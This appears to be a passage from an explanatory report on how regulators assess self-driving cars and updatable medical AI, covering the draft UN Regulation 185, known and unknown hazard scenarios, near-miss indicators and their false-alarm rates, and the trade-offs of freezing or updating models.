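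The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker searches for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Once the maker discovers such a scenario, it counts as known, and the maker can change the design or restrict the operational design domain. Before release, the maker must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown scenarios.

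Unknown scenarios are hard to measure, but the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough guide. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If test cars have recorded 2,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds of event occurred only once, the next unusual event has about a 2% chance of being of a new kind. The estimate works only while the cars stay on similar roads, and it depends on what counts as a new kind. It also does not predict how many of the new kinds will be dangerous.

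### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for driverless systems. The regulation was not yet legally final, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the approval as settled. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes the text as draft Regulation No. 185. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months, which gives them until late January 2027.

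Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, whose members each decide whether to adopt it. Both cover systems that do all the driving within a stated domain, even if a person must take over elsewhere.

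The maker has to provide several kinds of evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them from the draft template:

- The maker runs a safety management system covering development, production and use, with regular independent audits.
- It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that its simulations are credible.
- It submits a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
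- After release it monitors the vehicles, investigates safety incidents and reports them to the authorities.

The vehicles must also record safety data, which would help investigators reconstruct a crash. The authority can demand demonstrations or more tests if it doubts the maker's evidence.

The rules contain few numbers. The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but sets no maximum crash rate. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests with a pass mark. This suits a system that faces countless situations, since a maker could tune a car to pass any fixed list of tests. But two authorities could judge the same safety case differently,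 and countries that apply the regulation must accept each other's approvals.

The maker must also show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. As with Waymo's comparison, it is hard to calculate a crash rate for such drivers, but the standard is easier to apply to individual situations. For example, a careful driver would stop for a school bus, even though five other vehicles in Austin did not.

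Crashes are too rare to give a quick warning that an update has gone wrong, so regulators are also looking at near misses. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 that tested simple indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving in about 88% of comparisons.

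That is a good score, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ended in a crash, an alarm that caught 80% of crashes and also went off in 20% of normal stretches would be correct only once in 25,000 alarms. The indicator is more useful for comparing releases, because a rise in alarms after an update would show up within days.

Officials were already listing problems in October. The UK found that some requirements had no provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions didn't correspond to any requirement. Japan raised concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera image to choosing the manoeuvre. Their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed examining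 whether these systems need separate requirements. The UK also suggested more work on remote assistance, the weak point in Waymo's January school-bus violation.

The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). Sidley's lawyers think the US government will almost certainly not copy the UN text into law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on work zones and remote assistance. Comments are open until July 2027.

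### Freezing a model or letting it change

Suppose a fault in a frozen medical device harms one patient a week, and approving the repair takes 20 weeks. Waiting for approval then harms 20 patients. The maker could instead release the repair immediately, but if the repair introduces a new fault that harms five patients a week and goes unnoticed for 30 weeks, it harms 150. Immediate release harms fewer patients on average only if the chance of such a fault is below 20/150, or about 13%. This assumes that the review would catch the new fault, which it may not always do.

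In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should concentrate on continuous monitoring of risks, because even a frozen algorithm can become unsafe as patients and hospitals change. For example, a frozen test might detect 90% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients. In a ward where 10% of patients have the disease, about 67% of its alarms would be correct. In a ward where only 1% have it, about 15% would be correct, even though the software is the same.

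Critics of easy updates can cite Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad fixes. WP.29's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. It is difficult to decide which changes are significant, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in a rare situation while leaving its purpose and average score the same.

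A change control plan depends on the maker foreseeing which changes it will need. The maker of the intensive-care monitor could predict that it would want fewer false alarms. A carmaker could similarly plan to improve the detection of school buses, with tests for missed buses and needless stops. It would be much less likely to have planned for a police car weaving across a freeway to slow traffic, so a repair for that would need a full review while the fault was causing trouble. A plan broad enough to cover every repair would barely limit what the maker could change.

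The Netherlands has proposed another way to avoid approving each model update again for cars. In a presentation from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it suggested an "AI management system", under which authorities would regulate how a company handles data, develops and verifies models, and controls changes. Like the FDA's plan, this would speed up repairs. The FDA approves particular changes and tests, whereas the Dutch proposal relies on the company's general process, so it could also cover repairs that nobody foresaw. As with Waymo's crash record, however, success on common problems does not rule out failure on a rare one.

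Being able to undo an update strengthens the case for releasing it at once. The European Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the maker of the medical device noticed the new fault after three weeks and restored the old version, the bad repair would harm 15 people, and the old fault would harm another 17 in the rest of the 20-week review. Releasing at once would then be better on average unless the chance of a new fault was above 20/32, or 63%. But this works only for faults that are noticed quickly. If a new driving release caused one more death per 100 million miles than the last one, a fleet covering 4 million miles a week would run for about 25 weeks on average before the first extra death, and even then nobody could be sure the update had caused it.
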